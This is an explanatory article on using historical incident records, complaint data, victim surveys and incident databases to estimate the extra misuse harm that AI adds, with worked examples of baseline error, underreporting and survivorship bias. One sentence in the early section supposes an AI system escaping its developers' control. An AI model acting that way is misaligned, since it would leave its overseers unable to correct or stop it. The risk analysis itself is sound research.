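# Using Historical Incident Data to Estimate the Risk That AI Adds

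## What is marginal risk, and why does it need a baseline?

In the study of AI misuse, marginal risk is the expected harm with an AI system available minus the expected harm without it. Criminals broke into company networks and stole from bank accounts long before chatbots could help them, so an analyst can learn little about what an AI system contributed from the total harm cybercrime caused in a year. The analyst also needs a baseline, which is an estimate of how much harm would have happened without the system. This estimate often comes from records of past incidents.

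Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed an early framework for this kind of comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked how much misuse risk large general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download add relative to existing technologies, and found the research of the time insufficient to answer. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still describes most evaluations as failing to compare models systematically with existing tools.

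*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar comparison in European transport regulation, where a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. In AI there is less agreement about what to compare a new model with. Some developers use an earlier state of the world, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's. The baseline may therefore be a world without modern generative AI (a pre-AI baseline) or one that already contains the models released so far (a post-AI baseline).

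*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. But some AI risks have no baseline. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would be a new kind of event, so there would be no earlier rate to subtract.

### Expected harm and a worked example

Safety engineers usually treat risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For deliberate attacks it helps to split this further. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as a product of three numbers:

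expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

"Expected" has its statistical meaning here, an average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion counts as a $10 million loss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three-part structure. Its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine attack scenarios.

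An analyst finds the marginal risk by calculating the product with and without the AI system, then subtracting the second result from the first. Uplift is the increase that AI gives attackers in any of the three numbers. AI might let a gang write to more victims, or make each message more convincing. It might also raise the harm per success, for instance by helping an intruder pick out the most valuable files.

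Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a type of business fraud, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 50 successes and $10 million in expected harm. After an AI system becomes available, attempts rise to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, which gives 120 successes and $24 million. The marginal risk is $14 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $5 million, and the higher success rate alone $6 million. The remaining $3 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

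Then it turns out that the records missed three attempts in every four, and the true baseline was 4,000.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attempts, no AI | 1,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $10m |
| Recorded attempts, with AI | 1,500 | 8% | $200,000 | $24m |
| True attempts, no AI | 4,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $40m |
| True attempts, with AI | 6,000 | 8% | $200,000 | $96m |

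Harm with AI is 2.4 times harm without it in either pair of rows, but the marginal risk has risen from $14 million to $56 million. The missing factor of four applies to harm both with and without AI, so it cancels out of their ratio but not their difference. Marginal risk equals the baseline harm multiplied by one less than the ratio, so any error in the baseline changes the marginal risk by the same proportion.

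The ratio stays the same here only under the assumption that AI raises attempts by half, however many there were to begin with. If AI instead added a fixed 500 attempts, say from a set number of newcomers, the true figure with AI would be 4,500 attempts and $72 million. The ratio would drop to 1.8 and the marginal risk would be $32 million. Anterola and colleagues also assume a proportional increase in their model, but they caution that once AI systems run attacks by themselves at machine speed, the volume may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many criminals there are.

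### Why thresholds need the absolute figure

Relative figures are enough for some purposes. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, can show that one model helps attackers more than another even if nobody knows how many attackers exist. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the baseline in such studies as typically whatever a person could find by searching the internet.

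Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds for acceptable risk should refer to marginal risk in absolute terms. For example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The thresholds now in use are stated in deaths and dollars. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the state's law on frontier AI developers, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law includes a small baseline because it excludes risk from information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm", at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of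 billions of dollars in economic damage.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Individuals lose roughly $200 billion of that, businesses lose another $200 billion, and the rest is spent on defence. If AI raised this cost by 0.2%, it would add $1 billion a year. A 2% increase would add $10 billion, and a 20% increase would add $100 billion.

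Those percentages depend on the $500 billion estimate, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The uplift needed to add $100 billion could therefore be anything from 10% to 100%. An analyst who took the baseline from crime complaints would get a different result. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the main American collection point for reports of online crime, recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. Twenty per cent of that is $3.3 billion, a thirtieth of the $100 billion that the same percentage gives with the global estimate. Part of the gap comes from scope, because the complaints come mostly from the United States and cover only direct losses, while the global estimate includes clean-up and security spending. But the gap does not seem limited to one agency's data. *‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) compares a record $15.9 billion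 in reported scam losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

An inaccurate baseline matters less when the estimate is far from the threshold. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in limited form in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm, not counting the help that AI gives defenders. They use the $500 billion as their baseline, and every dollar figure in their model scales with it. The bottom of the interval is about $14 billion, still well above the Californian law's $1 billion threshold, so they base their strong claims on that comparison and treat the exact amounts as illustrative. However, their total combines a year of mostly small frauds, whereas the law concerns single incidents, so the total could far exceed $1 billion without any one case coming near the threshold.

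### What incident catalogues contain

An incident catalogue is any organised record of past harmful events. Most catalogues serve a purpose other than estimating risk, and that purpose determines which events they include.

Police and consumer complaint systems hold reports from people and firms who realised that someone had cheated or attacked them, knew where to report it and took the trouble. The FBI centre is the best-known example, and the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Report Fraud service collect similar data. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, the FBI centre received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024, of which about 256,000 involved a loss of money. The average loss was around $19,000 across all complaints but about $65,000 across complaints with a loss, so anyone using a figure for "harm per success" needs to know which of the two it is. The centre's total also doesn't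 show how much victims later got back from their banks or insurers.

Breach notices come from organisations legally required to disclose an incident, often because personal data leaked. This duty makes the records more complete within their scope, though that scope may exclude small firms and attacks that touched no protected data. California's law creates a similar catalogue for AI incidents. Under the text in AGORA, developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state is to publish an anonymised yearly summary from January 2027, so outside analysts will get totals but few individual cases.

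Security firms that respond to intrusions publish statistics on their cases, which come from organisations that noticed an intrusion and could pay for help. Insurance claims come from policyholders whose loss was covered by the policy and exceeded the deductible. Insurers check the claimed amounts before paying, while complaint systems generally don't check the losses people report.

Press-based databases contain only incidents that journalists heard about and thought worth reporting. Lukosiute and colleagues warn against taking average costs from databases of publicised or legally disclosed incidents, because those incidents are unrepresentative of what smaller businesses and government bodies typically suffer. An analyst who multiplies the loss from a typical publicised incident by a realistic number of attacks will get a baseline that is far too high.

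The newest kind of catalogue is an AI provider's misuse log. It lists attackers rather than victims, and only those the provider caught on its own service. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described an intruder who had used its Claude model to search stolen data and sort it by intelligence value. These logs are some of the most direct evidence of how criminals use AI, but they contain no baseline because attacks without AI never appear in them.

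Unlike all of these, victim surveys ask a sample of the population about incidents, including those nobody reported. Lukosiute and colleagues derived most of their $500 billion figure from two such surveys.

### Base rates, reference classes and the use of history

To get a baseline from a catalogue or survey, an analyst needs a base rate, which is how often an event has happened per year, per attempt or per potential victim. A rate per attempt can stand in for the chance of success in the formula, but a rate per year cannot. The base rate also depends on what counts as an incident. In the British business survey that Lukosiute and colleagues use, 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the past year, but only 16% of those suffered a negative outcome. The base rate is therefore 43% if any breach or attack counts, and about 7% if only those with a negative outcome count.

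Every base rate depends on a reference class, the set of past events that the analyst treats as comparable to the one in question. The American survey in the same work covers six crimes against individuals, and pooling them gives an expected loss of about $49 per adult per year. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of that. Non-delivery of goods was the most common of the six, affecting 3.2% of adults, but the average loss was only $117, which comes to less than $4 per adult. An analyst studying how AI-written shop listings might worsen non-delivery scams would therefore start with a baseline thirteen times too high if they used the pooled $49. A narrower class avoids this error but contains fewer past events, and for rare attacks there may be almost none.

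Assessors turn to history despite the many ways to go wrong, partly because there is precedent in other industries. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and note that regulators require banks to estimate their risks. American aviation rules cap the rate of catastrophic failure conditions at one per billion flight hours, a limit that is of little use unless someone can estimate the rate.

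The other reason to start from historical data is that it limits guesswork. An expert estimating the yearly number of ransomware attacks without data could give almost any figure, but one who starts from a base rate has to explain why the future should differ from it and by how much. Murray and colleagues, who rely heavily on base rates and case studies for their own baselines, add that numerical predictions can be proved wrong in a way that words like "significantly" can't. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and the yearly figures show no change, the modelers know to re-examine it. This check can catch a tenfold error, but it would probably miss a 20% rise, even though that would add $100 billion in damages. Lukosiute and colleagues consider the data on cybercrime damage too incomplete to reveal increases of that size directly.

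Historical data is also much more useful for estimating the harm without AI than the harm with it. In late 2025, Murray and colleagues judged that there were too few reports of AI-specific incidents for robust quantitative analysis. They estimated the harm without AI largely from historical records, and the effect of AI from benchmark scores and expert judgement.

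## How many incidents go unreported, and when does that matter?

Most victims of fraud never tell the authorities, so a catalogue of complaints records only part of the harm. How much this distorts an estimate of AI's contribution depends on what an analyst does with the count. A simple model shows why:

recorded incidents = true incidents × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of real incidents that end up in the catalogue. If 100,000 people fall for a certain scam in a year and 10% of them complain, the catalogue contains 10,000 cases. Using that number as a baseline would make the estimate of the marginal risk too low by a factor of ten. But an analyst who only wants to know whether the scam is spreading doesn't need the reporting rate, provided it stays constant, because it cancels when they divide one year's count by another's.

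The reporting rate doesn't cancel out if it changes. Suppose the scam again catches 100,000 people the next year, but 15% of them now complain. The catalogue grows by 50%, from 10,000 cases to 15,000, although fraud hasn't increased. If a new AI model came out between the two years, people could easily blame it for the increase.

| What happened | True incidents | Reporting rate | Recorded incidents | Apparent change |
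|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fraud, same reporting | 100,000 → 150,000 | 10% → 10% | 10,000 → 15,000 | +50% |
| Same fraud, more reporting | 100,000 → 100,000 | 10% → 15% | 10,000 → 15,000 | +50% |
| More fraud, less reporting | 100,000 → 150,000 | 15% → 10% | 15,000 → 15,000 | none |

The first two cases produce identical records, so nobody could distinguish them using the catalogue alone. In the last case, a real increase doesn't appear in the records. When few victims report, a small change in the reporting rate has a large effect on the count. For example, a rise from 4% to 5% increases the count by a quarter. Comparisons between kinds of fraud within a single year are also distorted if victims of one kind are more likely to report it than victims of another.

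### Complaints to the FBI and the FTC

Online fraud is a good case for judging the size of these effects because the United States has both long-running complaint systems and victim surveys. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives 859,532 for 2024, so complaints rose by 17%. Reported losses rose by 26%, from $16.6 billion to $20.877 billion. An increase from 5% to 5.9% in the share of victims who complained would alone account for the extra complaints.

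The FBI's figures have other limits as a baseline. One person may file several complaints, though analysts try to avoid counting the same loss twice. The counts by crime type add up to about 768,000, so nearly a quarter of complaints have no type, and a baseline for a particular crime will miss any untyped complaints about it. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, accounts for 3,611 complaints and $32 million in reported losses, or about $9,000 per complaint. That sum leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside specialists. Some victims also don't report any loss, and the FBI calls the figure artificially low.

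The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) runs Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools the FTC's complaints with those from other agencies and organisations. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), Sentinel took in more than 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, with losses of about $12.8 billion. Some of the FBI centre's complaints also go into Sentinel, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

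### How many victims report

*Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) describes a Gallup poll of 5,173 American adults, conducted with the Stop Scams Alliance in early 2026. Six per cent said a scammer had deceived them personally in 2025, and about one in ten said it had happened to someone in their household. Six per cent of the country's roughly 267 million adults is about 16 million people. The FBI centre classed 452,868 of its 2025 complaints as cyber-enabled fraud, fewer than three for every hundred victims implied by the poll. The comparison is rough because businesses and people who lost nothing also complain to the FBI, while Gallup's question included anyone who had given a scammer access to a financial account.

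The other two surveys asked about a whole lifetime, so their higher percentages can't serve as yearly rates. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found in *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) that 17% of 1,133 adults had at some point given money to a scammer. Consumer Reports surveyed 4,682 adults for its *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) and also arrived at 17%, made up of 7% who later got their money back and 10% who lost it for good.

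Gallup and AP-NORC asked victims whom they had told:

| Where victims reported | Gallup, scams in 2025 | AP-NORC, scams at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, card company or similar | 55% | 58% |
| State or local authorities | 18% | 28% |
| Federal authorities | 13% | 15% |

Gallup's federal figure includes reports to the FTC, while AP-NORC asked about federal law enforcement. In both polls, far more victims reported to banks than to the police, so bank records might be a better source of fraud data than crime complaints, if analysts could get them.

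Other research has found much lower reporting rates. The FTC cites a study based on several of its surveys in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles consumer complaints. A second study didn't rely on people's memories, but instead checked Sentinel for the names of victims in the records of nine FTC court cases. In cases with an average loss below $1,000, 2.0% of victims had filed a complaint, compared with 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. Part of the gap between these figures and the polls may exist because they count different people. Someone who never realised that a product was fraudulent can appear in a company's customer records, but won't tell a pollster about a scam.

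Victims' reasons for not reporting also suggest that the reporting rate could change quickly. Among the victims Gallup surveyed, 75% said they hadn't reported because they doubted it would help recover their money, and 58% were unsure where to report. A well-publicised refund scheme or a better-known reporting website could therefore increase the number of complaints even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

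### Estimates of the missing losses

If analysts knew the reporting rate, they could divide the recorded losses by it. The FTC tried this for 2024, and its estimates of total fraud losses range from $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion, with nearly all of the difference due to one assumption.

| Size of loss | Reported losses | High estimate: rate | High estimate: losses | Low estimate: rate | Low estimate: losses |
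|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154m | 2.0% | $7.7bn | 2.0% | $7.7bn |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791m | 6.7% | $11.8bn | 6.7% | $11.8bn |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8bn | 6.7% | $176bn | 100% | $11.8bn |

Only 13% of people who reported a loss had lost $10,000 or more, but they account for 93% of the money. None of the nine court cases had an average loss that large, so the FTC had no measured reporting rate for this group. The high estimate applies the 6.7% reporting rate to these losses anyway. The low estimate assumes that every victim who lost that much complained, which the FTC calls very conservative. The true rate must lie between the two, and the rate chosen directly affects the estimate of marginal risk. If AI increased fraud losses by 10%, it would add about $3 billion a year on the low estimate and about $20 billion on the high one.

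Others use a single multiplier. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) scales the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2024 up to at least $119 billion. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* does much the same with the FBI total for 2025. Both estimates are about seven times the reported figure. Multiplying each year by the same factor may give a better idea of the level of losses, but it adds no evidence about the trend, because the adjusted figures rise and fall at the same rate as the reported ones. The 2025 estimate also puts losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, again about seven times what victims reported. That would be right only if victims of AI-enabled scams complained as often as other victims and always recognised the AI.

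### Why surveys can be wrong too

Victim surveys, on which most of the $500 billion global estimate is based, have errors of their own. In the classic critique, *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley concluded that nobody should put any faith in the cybercrime loss estimates of the time.

Their main objection is that a few wrong answers can greatly inflate a national estimate. When researchers survey 1,000 people to represent a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate. Nobody checks whether the claims are true. Errors also don't cancel out, because a respondent can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report less than zero.

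In a 2006 FTC survey of identity theft, which reached about 5,000 people, the researchers threw out two implausible answers. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. The FTC's estimates from successive surveys were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. An analyst could not detect a 20% effect of AI in a series that varies this much.

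The problem is worse for rare crimes with very unequal losses. If 2% of people have suffered a crime, a survey of 1,000 contains only about 20 victims. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if losses were as concentrated as American wealth, about half of the estimated total would come from one victim. The 2006 survey likewise found only about 39 people whose details a thief had used to open new accounts.

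Counting victims is safer than adding up their losses, because one wildly wrong answer can change the count by only one. The share of victims can still be wrong if they are more or less willing than other people to take part. If they are five times as likely to respond, the survey will overstate their share about fivefold. False claims can also inflate the share, and if 1% of respondents invented a scam, they would account for a sixth of Gallup's 6%.

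Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the 2026 surveys. They drew on panels meant to represent the population, and Gallup's 6% corresponds to about 310 victims. Consumer Reports gives a median loss of $235, which a few huge answers can't change much. But multiplying the median by the number of victims doesn't give the total loss, because the largest losses account for most of the money. Estimating the total requires the mean, and one $50,000 answer in a sample of Gallup's size would still add about $2.6 billion to the estimate.

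Complaint data tend to understate losses because most victims never file a complaint, while surveys tend to overstate them because exaggerated answers inflate the totals. Neither includes scams that the victims never noticed.

### What changes the reporting rate

The number of complaints can jump just because the complaint form changes. In October 2020 the FTC replaced its online form overnight, cutting seven steps to two and telling visitors that a report would help protect their community. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) compared complaints just before and just after the switch, and found that completed online complaints rose by 28% in the following month. The number of visitors to the site didn't change, and neither did the number of complaints by phone, so the whole increase came from more people finishing the form.

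The mix of complaints changed too. The largest increases were in telemarketing and imposter scams, which reach many people, few of whom lose money. If a voice-cloning tool had come out that week, it would have appeared to cause the jump in imposter scams.

Easier reporting probably explains little of the growth in reported fraud losses since 2020. According to FTC testimony described in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, these losses have risen by nearly 430%, largely because more people report losing $100,000 or more. FTC figures for people aged 60 and over show that reports of losses above $100,000 rose by 351% between 2020 and 2024, while reports of losses under $10,000 rose by 39%. A simpler form should bring in reports of small losses at least as readily as reports of large ones. Victims of large frauds may have become more willing to report for some other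 reason, but a real increase in large frauds seems more likely.

A legal duty to report incidents can change the count more sharply than a new website can. Before the duty takes effect, a catalogue holds whatever organisations chose to disclose. Afterwards it should hold most incidents the law covers, and the count may keep rising for a while as organisations learn what they must report. Reporting under California's frontier AI law will probably go through this stage, so a higher total in the state's second yearly summary than in its first would be weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

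Publicity can also raise the count, especially in catalogues built from news stories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI drawn mostly from press reports, published a blog post in 2026 calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran an article on deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" and referred to the post as a study in the headline. Articles like this encourage people to look for more cases, which then enter the database.

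When a new category is introduced, there are no earlier figures to compare it with. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints in its 2025 report. It recorded 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of total losses. In its three-year tables for people over 60, the FBI marks the AI label as "not captured" for 2023 and 2024, so we can't tell from these figures whether AI-enabled fraud grew. The 2026 figures will allow a first comparison, but it will combine any growth in AI-enabled fraud with people's growing tendency to mention AI in their complaints.

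The label depends on two rates multiplied together:

AI-labelled complaints = true AI-enabled incidents × reporting rate × share of complaints that mention AI

If the share of complaints about AI-enabled crime that mention AI rose from 40% to 60%, the count would rise by half with no change in crime or in willingness to complain. Victims often can't tell what tools the criminals used. Of the 3,611 ransomware complaints, only 16 carried the AI label, and none of those 16 reported a loss. It is plausible that many victims don't recognise AI. The FBI takes as proof the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses, but the gap alone can't prove it, because the rest of the losses could have come from scams that used no AI.

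The label can also lead to overcounting. It covers any complaint that refers to AI, which seems to include complaints about a fake investment fund that only claimed to trade with AI. Even if every label were correct, the $893 million would not be an estimate of marginal risk, because a scam that used AI might have succeeded without it.

### A press-based database checked against mandatory reports

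Most incident catalogues have no independent count to compare them with, but one exists for self-driving car collisions in California. Companies that test these cars on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must also report how many miles their cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to test the AI Incident Database.

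They compared the two sources month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The database could still show trends if it recorded a steady fraction of the collisions, but the two series barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. Allowing for delays of up to six months in press coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

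Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemic monitoring, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", separately for each source. The two sources were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. They also searched the monthly numbers for lasting shifts and found five in the state's reports. Only two of these also appeared in the database. The shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 did not.

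Selective press coverage only partly explains this poor result. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, and the two series could not agree in those months because the state's series never fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. With so few cases, chance would have obscured the pattern even if journalists had picked collisions at random. The database's 75 incidents also include some outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, which the state's programme doesn't cover. A better-matched comparison might have scored higher, but an analyst using a press-based database elsewhere would face the same problems of small numbers and unclear scope.

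The mileage reports provide a measure of use, which neither count includes. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. That fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), but a count can hide a change in risk when people use a technology more. Few catalogues of AI misuse include any measure of use.

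Abraham and colleagues suggest that experts can get more from the database than statistical methods can. They read the articles behind the entries and identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads, Cruise's entry in 2022, and Cruise's exit after an accident in October 2023. They argue that this captures some of the most important changes in the state's data. But they already knew the industry's history and had access to the state's reports, so this was not a blind test.

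Where no mandatory reports exist, the database's errors are much harder to find. MIT's incident tracker, which sorts the database's entries by type of risk, shows fraud and manipulation making up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. The tracker carries a warning about sampling bias, and the share would also rise if journalists became more interested in AI scams. A low count is just as hard to interpret. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026), co-written by the database's founder and its lead editor, cautions that finding no matching incident does not mean there is no risk.

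Abraham and colleagues also applied their method to 296 deepfake incidents and found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022. The result held when they varied their model's settings, and they consider it sound enough to inform expert judgement. But every version of the model used the same reports, so these checks can't rule out that the rise came from a lasting increase in press coverage. They tried to correct for this with Google searches for "deepfake", and estimated how much people use deepfake software from its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub. We can't know whether those corrections were enough without an independent count of deepfakes.

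## What is lost when failed and undetected attacks are missing?

An analyst who applies a single reporting rate to a catalogue assumes that it misses every kind of incident equally. But successful attacks are often much more likely to be recorded than failed ones. A company will notice and call for help when criminals lock its files, but hardly anyone reports a scam email they deleted immediately. Using such a catalogue to estimate how often attacks succeed leads to survivorship bias, the error that comes from seeing only cases that passed a filter. Here, the filter is whether an attack was recorded, which depends on whether it succeeded.

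Suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times and succeed 100 times. The catalogue records 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. An AI system then doubles the number of successes.

| Case | Successes | Failures | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures, no AI | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Catalogue, no AI | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| True figures, with AI | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Catalogue, with AI | 180 | 80 | 69% |

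The true chance of success has doubled, but in the catalogue it has risen by less than two fifths. The catalogue overstates the absolute increase, however. If an analyst knows from another source that there were 1,000 attempts and multiplies that number by the catalogue's success rates, they will get 500 successes without AI and 692 with it. AI appears to add 192 successes, nearly twice the true number.

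The catalogue still gives the correct proportional change in the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. It is nine times as likely to record a success as a failure, so its odds are nine times the true odds both with and without AI. Both the true and the recorded odds therefore rise by a factor of 2.25. But the odds rise by that factor whether the chance of success goes from 10% to 20% or from 50% to 69%, so the analyst still needs the true chance of success either with or without AI. The factor would also be wrong if the chance of recording a success or a failure had changed by the time AI was in use.

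Some catalogues contain no failures, so their success rate is always 100%, whatever effect AI has. In this example, the number of recorded successes would still double from 90 to 180 if AI doubled the chance of success, but it would also double if AI doubled the number of attempts without changing the chance of success. The extra harm is the same in both cases, but to predict the effect of the next model, an assessor needs to know which one happened.

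### Why failures matter for uplift

AI adds risk partly by turning failures and abandoned plans into successes. In the example, the 100 extra successes all come from the 900 attempts that would otherwise have failed, and the catalogue left out 810 of those. To estimate how many failed attempts would have succeeded with AI, an analyst has to know why they failed. A coding assistant might help a criminal whose malware didn't run, but it would do little for one whose transfer the bank had blocked.

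Terrorism researchers have collected unusually good data on failures. *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks*, from the START research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017. Only 15 succeeded completely, and ten more in part. The authorities or others at least partly foiled 82% of the plots, mostly through government surveillance or informants who got involved early. The plotters' own plans failed in 16 cases, and in seven of those someone also intervened.

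When the police arrest plotters early, nobody finds out whether their bomb would have worked. The 16 cases are therefore a minimum for the number of plots in which a lack of skill mattered. Police work stopped far more plots than incompetence did, but this doesn't show that technical help from AI would have made little difference. The data also leave out people who gave up on a plan without telling anyone. The causes of failure are similarly uncertain for biological plots.

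Analysts can't assume that the missing failures resemble the recorded successes. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016) compared jihadist killings in the United States with unsuccessful plots between 1990 and 2014 and found several important differences. *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2025), which covers Europe, found that common methods for explaining terrorism can give different results depending on whether researchers count plots or attacks. Adjusting for the strength of a country's security services did not solve the problem. A fall in attacks could mean that fewer people want to carry them out or that the police have become better at stopping them, and a baseline built on attacks alone can't separate these two explanations.

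### Successes that nobody notices

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. A firewall automatically logs thousands of blocked intrusions, while a spy who quietly copies files may never appear in any record. If the catalogue in the example recorded 10% of successes and 90% of failures, it would contain 10 successes and 810 failures, a success rate of 1.2%. After AI doubled the true rate, the catalogue would show 2.7%. An estimate based on those rates would be that AI added about 15 successes per 1,000 attempts, when it actually added 100.

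AI could also make intruders harder to detect. If it doubled successful attacks from 100 to 200 but halved the share that anyone noticed, from 10% to 5%, the catalogue would list 10 successes both before and after.

Legal reporting duties can miss espionage too. Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of the service. Ransomware often meets this threshold because it stops systems from working, whereas spies usually want the systems to keep running. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations as a Mandatory Cybersecurity Reporting Regime*, used freedom of information requests to find out what operators reported in 2024. The English health department had received 54 reports. Six met the threshold, of which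 five were ransomware attacks and one was a power cut.

For comparison, Ali and Hicks reviewed the 14 real attacks described in advisories that the American cybersecurity agency CISA published in the same year. Five involved espionage and five ransomware. These counts don't give the true share of espionage, because intelligence agencies choose what to publish and spies may have less interest in hospitals than in other targets. Still, an analyst who used the English health reports to estimate the baseline for state espionage would get zero.

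Ali and Hicks found 30 cybersecurity reports under the regulations across all the authorities they asked. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 "highly significant and significant" incidents in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks infer that about two thirds of such incidents may escape the reporting system, although the centre also deals with organisations that the regulations don't cover. Five of the 30 reports came from Scottish health boards affected by a breach at the same supplier, so the total also includes some double counting.

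A bill the British government introduced in November 2025 would extend the definition of an incident to events merely "capable of" causing harm. That could bring more failed attacks into the records.

### How inclusion rules shape the numbers

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that an AI incident has to pass through before it reaches a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definition. If each filter let through 70% of incidents, only about 12% would reach the database. Failed attacks often don't pass the first filter because they cause no visible harm. The AI Incident Database does accept "near harm" events, but journalists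 have little reason to write about an attack that failed.

The Global Terrorism Database contains more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), it includes an attack only if the attackers were "out the door", on their way to carry it out. A bomb that fails to go off counts as an unsuccessful attack, while planning and buying supplies don't count. Analysts can therefore calculate a success rate, but only for attacks that someone launched.

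Suppose 100 groups plan attacks, 20 launch one and 10 succeed. The database would give a success rate of 50%. If AI helped 20 more groups get past the planning stage and half of them succeeded, the success rate would still be 50%, and all of the uplift would appear as extra attempts. This causes no error if the analyst counts only launched attacks as attempts. But multiplying the database's 50% by a police estimate of 100 plots would give 50 successes without AI, five times the true number.

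Company disclosures depend on how much an incident matters to investors. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* describes a rule that gives companies listed in the United States four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The threshold varies by company, since a $5 million loss could be material for a small company and trivial for a large bank. Most failed attacks fall below this threshold for any company.

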